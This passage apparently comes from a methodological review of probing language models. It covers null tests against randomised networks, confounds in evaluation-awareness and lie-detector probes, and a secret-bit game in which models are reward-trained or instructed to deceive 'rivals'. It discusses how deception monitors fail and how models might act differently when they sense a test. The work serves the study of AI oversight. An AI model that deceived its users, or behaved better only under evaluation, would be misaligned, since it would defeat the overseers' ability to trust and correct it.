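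*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) defines information in a way that accounts for limited data. This measure, Bayesian mutual information, does not obey the data-processing inequality, so a layer can increase it by making a property easier to learn.

Another reply restricts the probe to what a later part of the network could read. For a family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, one can define

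$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

where each $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest expected logarithmic loss that any member of the family can reach, without the activation in the first term and with it in the second. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear predictors of a two-valued label, the quantity is zero exactly when the two classes have the same mean activation.

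In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that $\mathcal{V}$ should match a component of the network. To study grammar, they modeled their probe on an attention head, the only part of a transformer that combines information from several words. The probe learns its own attention weights between words. It scores a possible syntax tree by multiplying the weights along the tree's edges and dividing by the total for all possible trees. They estimated that the tree of an average English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information, and the probe recovered 28.0 of them from BERT's best layer. The probe did not achieve a comparable result on an untrained network of the same design.

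An attention head in BERT could therefore recover most of the tree from its input, and training made this possible. But none of BERT's own heads produced attention weights that closely resembled a syntax tree. The heads may each compute part of the tree, or BERT may not use the information in this form.

### Testing against randomised networks

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found voxels whose activity was significantly related to the emotional content, because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. If 10,000 voxels contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of passing as significant, about 500 will pass.

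*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a language model. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights. At each layer, they tested whether sentiment correlated with the main directions in which the activations vary. Some correlations appeared significant without a correction for multiple tests. A simple probe also scored above chance in cross-validation.

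The researchers expect a standard correction to remove the correlations. A correction is no help when a score is far above chance but no higher than a random network would give, so the paper also proposes a test for this case. A researcher builds $B$ null models, here networks with the same architecture but random weights, and runs the whole analysis on each. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

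where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained network and $T_{\text{null}}^{(b)}$ is the score on null model $b$. If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, $\hat p = 4/101$, or about 0.04. The added 1s ensure that the p-value is never zero and keep the false-positive rate at its stated level for any $B$. With 100 null models the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0099, and with 20 it is about 0.048.

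The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, using 100 null models for each. For *sentiment*, they averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 review sentences and trained a linear probe at every layer. At every layer, the probe on the trained network did much better than random guessing, but the test could not distinguish it from probes on random networks. The gap did widen towards the later layers. Random networks plausibly do this well because averaging preserves differences in word frequency.

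The part-of-speech probes were trained on individual tokens from 500 sentences. Their accuracy on the trained BERT peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only these layers beat the null models, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always picks the most common tag.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. Other researchers had used this task as evidence that language models contain a map of the world. This time the null models kept the trained word vectors and had random weights only in the transformer layers. The measure was $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts. The word vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, so much of the apparent map was present before the first transformer layer. In the null models, $R^2$ fell to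 about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and at the last layer the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation among the null models.

That figure of 25 measures how certain we can be that training improved the score, but it tells us little about the size of the improvement. Random networks of the same design have scores so close to one another that even a small improvement stands out. The trained layers do improve the linear readout of place, but reporting only the final $R^2$ would credit them with much of the accuracy that comes from the word vectors.

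The researchers warn against reading a null result as evidence that the information is missing. BERT's early and late layers do contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already linearly decodable from the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers, so the trained network has no measurable advantage there. Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo's second layer also suggest that a trained and an untrained network can reach similar scores from different sources, one using context and the other word identity. Comparing scores alone would not reveal this difference.

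What a positive result means depends on the null model. If a probe scores higher on the trained network than on one with entirely random weights, training helped somewhere, possibly only in the word vectors. If it also beats a random network that keeps the trained word vectors, the layers above them contributed. Comparing a network with a partly trained copy of itself isolates what later training added. Shuffling the labels tests only whether the score is better than chance, the weak standard that the randomised networks were meant to replace. The paper also suggests rotating all the activations at random, which tests claims about individual coordinates. The rotation can't test a claim that a property is linearly decodable, because a refitted linear probe can rotate its weights to match and score exactly as before.

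### Choosing among many probes

The salmon example also illustrates the problem of running many tests, which arises whenever a researcher searches many layers, directions or features and reports the best. *Sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, make such a search especially broad. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, considers a set of 32,000 features. If none were related to sentiment, about 1,600 would still pass an uncorrected test at the 5% level.

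Enkhbayar applied a correction for false discoveries to the 512 most active features in a small language model. The method gives each feature a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about sentiment. It keeps a feature only if it predicts sentiment better than its copy by a margin chosen to hold false discoveries to 10% on average. The method kept 129 features. Enkhbayar describes the other three-quarters as noise or spurious correlation, but a feature that misses a strict threshold may still be associated with sentiment.

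Nguyen and colleagues also chose from many candidates when they looked for a direction that separates tests from ordinary use. They computed mean-difference probes from six datasets at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which made 480 probes. For each dataset, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on one set of labelled prompts and set the classification threshold on the same prompts. The six selected probes scored between 0.642 and 0.829, which is somewhat inflated because the same prompts were used to choose the layers.

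We can roughly estimate how much luck could add. If there are 200 prompts of each kind and no direction carries any signal, the AUROC of a single direction varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.029. The best of 80 independent directions would score about 0.57 on average, and the best of 480 about 0.59. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so real layers offer fewer independent chances. With that many prompts, luck alone could not produce the 0.816 of the probe that Nguyen and colleagues finally adopted. They had computed its direction from a separate set of simple questions about whether the model was being tested, so only the choice of layer depended on the scoring prompts. The probe with the top score, 0.829, came from the same dataset as the scoring prompts.

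The study's control was less demanding. It used random directions at the chosen layer, which had an AUROC of 0.517. A count of special characters in the prompt did better, at 0.598. A probe chosen as the best from 80 layers can easily beat a random direction that nobody selected. A random direction in a real network can also pick up signals such as prompt length, so the best of 80 could score well above 0.57. A fairer control would draw a random direction at every layer and keep the best.

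The same principle lets a researcher combine selection with the randomised-network test. If the researcher tests 12 layers separately, the simplest correction requires a p-value below $0.05/12$, or about 0.004, which is smaller than 100 null models can produce. Instead, the researcher can compare the best layer's score in the trained network with the best layer's score in each null model. 100 null models are then enough, because the trained network and the null models benefit equally from the search over layers.

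Held-out testing corrects the inflation in the score itself. A researcher can fit the probes on one part of the data, choose the layer and threshold on another, and report the score on a third. Nguyen and colleagues partly did this by testing their six best probes on other datasets with the threshold fixed. However, they also used those results to choose among the six, so an unbiased score for the final probe would need another dataset.

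How the data are split also affects a probe's accuracy. The city sentences include one true and one false sentence about each city. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on a random 80% of them, and it learns only whether a city's training sentence was true. For about 80% of the test sentences, the other sentence about the same city was in the training set with the opposite label, so the probe gets them wrong. It can only guess on the rest, so its expected accuracy is 10%, even though the labels are balanced. Keeping both sentences about a city on the same side of the split avoids this.

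The probes on random networks were also scored on held-out sentences, so held-out testing cannot replace a null model. It also does not control for other differences between the two groups of inputs, such as length or format, because the held-out inputs usually differ in the same way.

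## What else might separate the two sets of inputs?

Researchers usually name their two sets of inputs after one property, such as "honest" and "deceptive". If the sets come from different sources, they will differ in other ways too, and a trained network may represent several of these differences. A probe learns whatever helps separate the sets, and its training labels don't specify which difference the researcher meant.

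Suppose that each property $j$ adds a fixed vector $v_j$ to the activation of every input that has it. Let $d_j$ be the share of inputs with property $j$ in the first set minus the share in the second. The mean activation difference is then

$$\delta = \sum_j d_j\, v_j$$

The property under study contributes one term to this sum. Any other property that contributes a term is a *confound*. Held-out inputs from the same two sets have the same $d_j$, apart from sampling error, so a probe that relies on a confound will also classify them accurately.

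For example, suppose evaluation prompts differ from deployment prompts by one standard deviation on a coordinate that represents the context, and by three on an independent coordinate that represents the layout. With the Gaussian formula given earlier, the best linear probe is 94% accurate on held-out prompts. If the network did not represent the context, the accuracy would still be 93%. The researcher can clearly distinguish these two networks only by crossing the factors, so that half the prompts in each context have each layout. The best probe is then 69% accurate on the first network and 50% on the second.

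### Common confounds

Format and length often vary together. Test questions tend to come from benchmarks, which are standard collections with a fixed layout such as multiple choice, while ordinary requests come from chat logs. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), the benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the chat messages.

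Topic becomes a confound when the sets come from different periods or websites. To test whether a model saw a text in training, researchers often compare texts from before and after the model's training cutoff. WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia passages about events, follows this design. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) separated WikiMIA's two periods with about 0.86 accuracy without using anything the model computed from the passages.

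Deceptive examples may also contain more dramatic language or more villainous characters than honest ones, as Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, so a probe may pick up their tone. The wording of instructions can be an even stronger cue. Several datasets for training lie probes open each prompt with an instruction to be honest or to deceive, as Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. The instruction then predicts the label perfectly, whatever the model writes.

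The token position where the researcher reads the activations also matters. After the model has processed the answer to a question, its activations may carry information about whether it could have answered correctly. If one set of questions is slightly harder, a probe at that position could separate the sets by difficulty. Braun, who looks for signs that a model saw particular test questions in training, therefore reads the activations just before the answer begins.

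### A test or the layout of a test?

Nguyen and colleagues' probe is part of research on *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it. A model with this ability might behave better in a safety test than in real use. Devbunova asked whether such probes detect a prompt's context or only its layout.

The experiment used four sets of prompts and one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which cover general knowledge, school science and arithmetic. The ordinary requests were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats. Devbunova sampled 1,076 of them to match the benchmark questions in length.

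To separate context from layout, Devbunova needed ordinary requests that looked like test questions. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, sorted the ShareGPT requests by the kind of reasoning they required, set aside those that fitted no benchmark, and rewrote the others in benchmark format. For instance, a request suited to MMLU became a multiple-choice question with exactly four options. Devbunova instructed DeepSeek-V3 to preserve the original task and not to mention a test. For test material in a casual format, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations.

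The standard probe was trained only on the benchmark questions and the ordinary requests, as in earlier studies. The paired probe was trained on all four sets, so format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each layer-24 probe classified as evaluation.

| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8 | 98.5 |
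| Opening lines from MuTual | evaluation | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary requests | deployment | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | deployment | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's classifications matched the format in every row. Tone had almost no effect. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ordinary requests in academic language without changing their layout, the probe classified close to 0% of them as evaluation. The results were similar at all layers tested, from 8 to 31.

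The rewriting also introduced a confound. Some of the new multiple-choice questions came with an answer already filled in, and the standard probe classified only 55–70% of these as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%, so the filled-in answers had obscured part of the effect.

These results undermine the standard probe as evidence for a representation of context, but the model might still infer from a request's format that it is being tested. That inference would be reasonable, since people seldom send a chatbot a neatly formatted multiple-choice question unless they are testing it. A probe that detected the inference would also classify the rewritten requests as evaluation. The "deployment" label records where a request came from, which is not in the model's input. The experiment therefore shows that format determines the probe's output, but not whether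 the probe detects the format itself or an inference the model draws from it.

A confound can undermine the evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false. The paired linear probe could still separate evaluation from deployment after format had stopped being a useful cue, so Devbunova concludes only that the usual training sets fail to isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

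What the paired probe learned is less certain. Devbunova tested it on a held-out fifth of the same four sets, and both deployment sets began as ShareGPT requests, so the probe could have learned to recognise the kinds of things ShareGPT users ask about. Its perfect score on MuTual supports this explanation, because the opening line of a conversation gives a model little reason to suspect a test. Both probes also classified every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for safety testing, as deployment, so the distinction the paired probe learned did not extend to those tests.

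### Honest falsehoods

Probes for lies and deception have a similar problem, because a deceptive statement is usually also false and often occurs in a story or role-play. Gupta and colleagues tested two probes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which both use the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One was trained on factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and the other on short scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

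Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts that lead the model to produce falsehoods without trying to mislead anyone. In one test, it completes a sentence about the Mona Lisa sarcastically. In another, it plays a game in which only wrong answers are allowed. In a third, it is an actor rehearsing the part of a student and recites the excuse "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." They labelled all the responses honest, so any response a probe flagged counted as a false positive.

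Both probes wrongly flagged 87% to 100% of the responses in the sarcasm, wrong-answers-only, counterfactual and recital tests. They wrongly flagged fewer than 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line or spoke as a visiting alien. When the model answered as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the responses and the instruction probe flagged 4%. The results for the same responses from the same network therefore depended on the probe's training data.

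In the recital, paraphrase and translation tests, the model repeats lies from the role-play dataset, so the content of a lie is not enough to trigger the probes reliably. It may matter more whether the model is speaking as the character who tells the lie. But the translations are in Spanish, and the paraphrase that Gupta and colleagues print surrounds the line with harmless commentary. Since they averaged the probe's output over the whole response, the commentary could have diluted the signal. The alien test may also contain fewer falsehoods than the others, since the alien in the printed example correctly names Russia as the largest country.

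The developers have a good case for their probes too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probes only on instructed statements and simple role-play, but report AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out cases of strategic deception. This is stronger evidence than a high score on data similar to the training set. According to Moustafa and colleagues, the developers also report near-perfect results for a probe applied to the activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in.

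These scores are compatible with the failures that Gupta and colleagues found. An AUROC averages over all the honest responses in the test set. If 2% of them are sarcastic and score higher than every lie, while the other 98% score lower, the AUROC is still 0.98. A false-positive rate on sarcasm covers only that 2%, and it also depends on the chosen threshold.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the probe. A monitor that sends suspicious transcripts to a human reviewer could still be useful if sarcasm and play-acting are rare in its traffic. A claim that the model represents an *intention to deceive* is harder to defend, since sarcasm and recital involve no such intention. According to Gupta and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can detect deception-related topics instead of deception.

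### What counts as a lie in a role-play?

Von Klinski and colleagues also tested probes on role-play, but with a different definition of a lie. They asked three language models factual questions under 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They call a response a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a default assistant, even when it fits the persona. They argue that users see the same misinformation whatever the reason for it.

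A probe should flag a medieval peasant's false beliefs under this definition, but not under the one that Gupta and colleagues use. Falsehood is the target in one study and a confound in the other, so no probe could satisfy both definitions on the same responses. A researcher has to choose a definition before deciding which differences to control for.

Von Klinski and colleagues first tested probes with each response placed after the prompt that had produced it. On Llama 3.3 70B, most probes from earlier work ranked true answers above false ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could have separated them by the prompt alone. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt and tested the probes again.

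They also built three tests in which truth runs against a likely confound:

- *Likelihood.* The prompt contains worked examples in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, so the model finds a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- *Persona belief.* The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but may or may not say so.
- *Compliance.* The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

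The table gives AUROCs for five probes from this comparison and for a new one that von Klinski and colleagues propose.

| Training data for the probe | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements by the assistant | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
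| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With a shared prompt, two of the probes fell below chance, which suggests that much of their earlier success came from the difference between prompts. The shared prompt also means that the true answer now disobeys the persona instruction and is one the model would be unlikely to give, so a probe that tracks compliance or likelihood would rank it too low.

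All five earlier probes in the table score below 0.5 on compliance, which seems to support this explanation. But the compliance scores do not consistently match the results with a shared persona prompt. The probe trained on pairs of replies to the same prompt has the most extreme reversal on compliance, at 0.032, yet its score hardly changed when the personas shared a prompt. The reverse happened on another model, Gemma 4 31B, where the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confound tests but scored 0.171 with a shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that other confounds probably remain to be found.

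The researchers trained their new probe on true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, and on prompts that order the model to answer a yes/no question incorrectly. For those prompts, the true answer is both disobedient and improbable, so neither compliance nor likelihood consistently matches truth across the training set. As the researchers say, perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising because they designed the training data to achieve them. The persona results are better evidence, since the training data contained no such personas. The probe scored at least 0.900 on all three models, with both the original and shared prompts. These tests all used single questions under an explicit persona prompt, so the results may not apply to a model that drifts into a persona during a long conversation.

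### Matched pairs and decorrelated factors

In the sum at the start of this section, a researcher wants $d_j$ to be zero for every property except the one under study. They can approximate this with a *matched pair*, two inputs that differ as little as possible in other ways. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) computes a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt introduces the other party as a real user and the other as an AI evaluator. Topic and layout cancel within each pair, but the words "user" and "evaluator" differ, so the direction may partly represent vocabulary.

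Matching the training pairs also leaves the test set untouched. Heidari and colleagues scored ordinary chats against questions from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. For each of six models, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer. If $w$ is the direction from the matched pairs, the average scores of the two test sets differ by

$$w \cdot \delta_{\text{test}} = \sum_j d_j^{\text{test}}\,(w \cdot v_j)$$

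where $d_j^{\text{test}}$ is the difference in how often property $j$ occurs in the two test sets. Chats and MASK questions differ in topic and format, and $w$ need not be perpendicular to the vectors for these properties. Such confounds can raise the score or lower it. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, which would be odd if the test sets differed only in whether they were evaluations.

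*Decorrelating* the factors means combining them so that none predicts another, as in Devbunova's four sets. Negated sentences are a simple way to do this for truth and likelihood. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an online study of probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, raises the worry that a truth probe may only detect statements that people are likely to make. In a comment on the study, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth* recommends sentences such as "The city of Beijing is not in China." The correlation between truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B gives the sentence is −0.63 among negated sentences about cities and −0.89 among those about Spanish translations. Truth probes often worked well on these sentences too, so likelihood alone cannot explain their success.

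Each factor with two values doubles the number of combinations, so the six confounds listed earlier would give 64 kinds of input for each label, and some are hard to write. For example, DeepSeek-V3 had to set aside requests that didn't fit any benchmark format, which may have changed the mix of topics. A crossed design also controls only for the factors the researcher thought of, and the intervention that creates one contrast can introduce another, as the filled-in answers did.

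### Subtracting what the surface explains

Sometimes the researcher cannot rewrite the inputs. A benchmark that may have leaked into a model's training data is already fixed, and the only available comparison may be with other questions that the model has not seen. Braun therefore tries to measure how much a probe adds to the best classifier of surface differences. This classifier uses the average of the token vectors before any layer has acted on them, short sequences of characters, counts such as length and the share of digits, and the probability that an unrelated language model gives the text. At layer $\ell$, the *excess separability* is

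$$\Delta_\ell = A_\ell - A_{\text{surface}}$$

where $A_\ell$ is the accuracy of the probe on the activations and $A_{\text{surface}}$ is the accuracy of the surface classifier.

Braun defines this quantity and then shows that using it to test for contamination is unsafe. In simulations without contamination, a test based on the largest $\Delta_\ell$ should have raised a false alarm about 5% of the time. It did so 3% of the time with 96 surface features and 99% of the time with 1,200. The surface difference was no weaker in the larger set, but the classifier had to fit more weights to the same number of examples, and its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570. Subtracting this lower accuracy left more of the surface difference in $\Delta_\ell$, where it looked like contamination.

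The revised test compares layers with one another instead:

$$T = \sum_\ell w_\ell \big(A_\ell - A_\ell^{\text{placebo}}\big), \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 0$$

The weights $w_\ell$ sum to zero, so any term that is constant across layers cancels, including $A_{\text{surface}}$. The placebo term is needed because surface differences may be easier to decode at some layers than at others. To estimate it, Braun splits the unseen questions into two groups that differ on a surface feature and trains probes to separate them. Neither group was in the training data, so the resulting curve reflects surface differences alone. On WikiMIA, this curve varied by up to 29 percentage points across layers.

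Braun's protocol is inconclusive on WikiMIA because the surface classifier already separates the sets too well. It found no contamination in four comparisons between training and validation texts from the Pile, the tested models' training corpus. In those comparisons, the surface accuracy was close to 0.5, so the sets were well matched, but the models had seen most of the training texts only about once.

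The most informative test used models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated by adding a random selection of questions from the PIQA benchmark to the training data, either 7 or 50 times. Random selection removes systematic differences between the seen and unseen questions, and the surface accuracy was no higher than 0.515. One of four comparisons gave a p-value of 0.0075, but it came from the model trained on the questions 7 times, although 50 repetitions should have produced a clearer difference. Braun then repeated the placebo estimate with different random splits and found that it varied more than the statistic did under the null hypothesis. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745.

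A surface baseline is thus an estimate with its own error, which here was large enough to create an apparent discovery. The null results are also limited, because the test can miss contamination. In simulations, it detected contamination 80% of the time when accuracy rose by roughly one or two percentage points between the first layer and the peak. It would also miss a trace of memory that was equally easy to decode at every layer, since the weights cancel it.

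### Shifted test sets

A researcher can leave the training data unchanged and test the probe on inputs in which the suspected confound has changed. Gupta and colleagues recommend negative controls, which are inputs that share surface cues with the target but lack the target. Their sarcasm and recital prompts are examples. They also suggest writing down two to five rival explanations before the experiment, so that the controls address each one.

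A score far below chance on a shifted set can be especially informative. Moustafa and colleagues tested their deception probes on a set of questions about whether the model knows how to carry out a hazardous task, where the lies are denials of knowledge the model has. Logistic regression had AUROCs of 0.14 and 0.13 at the two depths they tested, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. One possible reason is that the denials sound like a cautious assistant, while the honest answers admit to dangerous knowledge. A probe that had learned to associate deception with harmful content would then reverse the ranking.

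Moustafa and colleagues trained and tested a different probe within this set, and it reached 0.94 and 0.95. The information may therefore have been present, and the original probe may have learned the wrong direction. But the within-set probe too could have relied on the cautious tone of the denials, and it used activations from after a follow-up question about deception rather than from the answer itself. Deciding between these explanations would require honest denials from a model that really lacks the knowledge, as well as lies that claim knowledge it does not have.

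## Does a fall in a probe's score show that a model has lost or hidden something?

Suppose a truth probe works on one version of a model and fails on a later version, or works under one prompt and fails under another. Deception-probe scores have fallen, for instance, after reinforcement learning (training by reward) that did not target the probe. A natural conclusion is that the model has stopped representing the truth or has learned to hide it. But several different changes could have lowered the score:

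- *The information is gone.* No probe of any kind could recover the property from the activations.
- *The information has moved.* It now lies along another direction or at another layer. If the mean difference turns through a right angle, a frozen probe that uses the old direction can fall to chance, while a refitted probe does as well as before.
- *The information has changed form.* The network might now mark the property by the size of a coordinate regardless of its sign, as in the earlier example of two classes with equal means. A linear probe would then miss it.
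- *The probe was reading something else.* It relied on another property, which matched the truth in the first condition but not in the second. The model's representation of the truth may not have changed at all.

The way a model represents information can change without further training. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. These changes mostly affected topics the conversation was about. Replaying a script written by a different model had a similar effect.

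### A game with a secret bit

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to isolate the case in which the probe reads something else. Each trial begins with a system prompt that states a secret bit, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user then claims to be the model's ally or rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, and the letters' meanings change from trial to trial (in one trial, L might mean 0 and K might mean 1).

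| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, because the model should be honest on those. The secret bit and the prescribed answer are equal on all of these trials, so a probe for either one learns from the same activations and labels and ends up with the same weights. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two labels *perfect aliasing*. Testing the probe on held-out ally trials cannot show which of the two it detects, because the labels agree there too.

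On rival trials the two labels are opposites, and this ties the two AUROCs together. Let $s$ be the probe's score, $t$ the secret bit and $a$ the prescribed answer. Since $a = 1 - t$, the rival trials with $a = 1$ are exactly those with $t = 0$. Leaving ties aside,

$$\text{AUROC}_a = P(s_{a=1} > s_{a=0}) = P(s_{t=0} > s_{t=1}) = 1 - \text{AUROC}_t$$

where each subscript on $s$ names the group from which a trial is drawn at random. Counting a tie as half a success, as usual, leaves the result unchanged. For example, suppose two rival trials with a secret bit of 1 score 0.1 and 0.3, and two with a secret bit of 0 score 0.2 and 0.8. The trial with the bit 1 scores higher in one of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25 for the truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

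The two AUROCs sum to one for any network because of the labels alone, so the sum doesn't determine which label the probe tracks on rival trials. That depends on how the network represents the two labels. Suppose the secret bit shifts one coordinate by 3 standard deviations and the prescribed answer shifts a second, independent coordinate by 2. The two shifts always go together on ally trials, so the best linear probe has weights $(3, 2)$ and an accuracy of 96%. On rival trials the second shift reverses, so the probe's average scores for the two values of the secret bit differ by $3 \times 3 - 2 \times 2 = 5$, and its AUROC for the secret bit is 0.84.

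Exchanging the strengths, so that the prescribed answer has the larger shift, leaves the accuracy on ally trials at 96% but gives an AUROC of 0.16 for the truth on rival trials. Both networks contain the secret bit, and a probe that read only the first coordinate would have an AUROC of 0.98 in one and 0.92 in the other.

### What the probes found

Jayabahu trained several language models on the game with reinforcement learning and instructed other models to deceive rivals. For each model, Jayabahu fitted one probe for the secret bit on ally trials and another on both ally and rival trials. The table gives both probes' AUROCs at the final layer on held-out rival trials.

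| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
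| Mistral-7B, reward-trained, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first row averages three training runs. The score of 0.006 is so far below chance that it reflects a nearly perfect ranking in reverse, as with the negated city sentences earlier. A linear probe can also rank the same activations correctly, as the probe fitted on both kinds of trial shows. The 0.006 alone is therefore not evidence that reward training erased the truth from this model or taught it to conceal the truth.

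The last two models learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the secret bit, so about half their answers were false. Probes fitted on their ally trials ranked rival trials mostly by the truth. The two Llama models in the table started from the same weights and differed only in training step size and batch size. Both had perfect aliasing, but the probe reversed in only one.

Fitting a probe on both kinds of trial works because the secret bit and the prescribed answer no longer always match. The bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, so in a balanced mixture, trials with a bit of 1 and trials with a bit of 0 have the same averages for the prescribed answer and the speaker's role. If the activations contained only those two features, a linear probe could not learn the bit, because by the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, no linear predictor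 would have a lower expected loss than a constant.

The table scores the probes only on rival trials, so it doesn't rule out a probe that reverses the prescribed answer. Such a probe would score perfectly on rival trials and fail on ally trials, but Jayabahu did not keep the scores on held-out ally trials. The probes' weights make a reversal unlikely. In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the two probes' final-layer directions was 0.53 to 0.59, whereas a reversed copy of the ally-fitted probe would have a cosine of −1 with the original.

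### How far the result reaches

The probe fitted on both kinds of trial also had more training data, about 700 examples compared with about 350 for the ally-fitted probe, and Jayabahu did not repeat the comparison with equal numbers. More ally trials would not have separated the two labels, so the difference in data is unlikely to explain a reversal, but the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed to the perfect score.

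The better probe also needed rival trials labelled with the truth. Someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught deceiving anyone may have no such examples.

The main limit is that the system prompt states the secret bit. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial already scored 1.000 by layer 4, so it may have read a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model had worked out. The result also shows only what can be decoded, not what the model believes or uses. In steering tests, the better truth probe's direction usually affected the answers less than the ally-fitted probe's direction did.

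To address the copying problem, Jayabahu wrote a version in which the model must infer the bit. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit is 0 here, but it would be 1 if the rule said "more" or if the numbers were swapped. Neither the order of the numbers nor the wording of the rule predicts the bit by itself, nor does any weighted sum of the two.

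In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. Separate probes could read the order of the numbers and the direction of the rule perfectly at layers 8 and 16. Linear probes could read the order and the direction well before they could read the bit, which is evidence that the later layers combined the two. The ally-fitted probe again fell below chance, to 0.374 at layer 40.

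This version supports the main argument but does not reproduce the most striking result. The model answered falsely on only 54.5% of rival trials and correctly on only 73.3% of ally trials. Three attempts to use reinforcement learning to train a model to tell allies an inferred bit and rivals its opposite all failed. So no experiment has shown a near-zero score in a reward-trained model that always deceives rivals about an inferred bit.

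A further control showed that a probe can confuse the bit with a different property. When the rule was always "greater", the bit depended only on which number was larger, and a probe could read it by layer 8. Jayabahu then froze that probe and reversed the rule. The frozen probe's AUROC fell to 0.000 at layers 16 and 20, although a refitted probe scored 1.000 there.

### Frozen or refitted?

Jayabahu also compared frozen and refitted probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 versions of the instruction about rivals. The mildest told the model to consider whether revealing the value was wise, and the strictest told it to lie whenever a rival asked. The model's weights did not change, so further training could not have removed anything.

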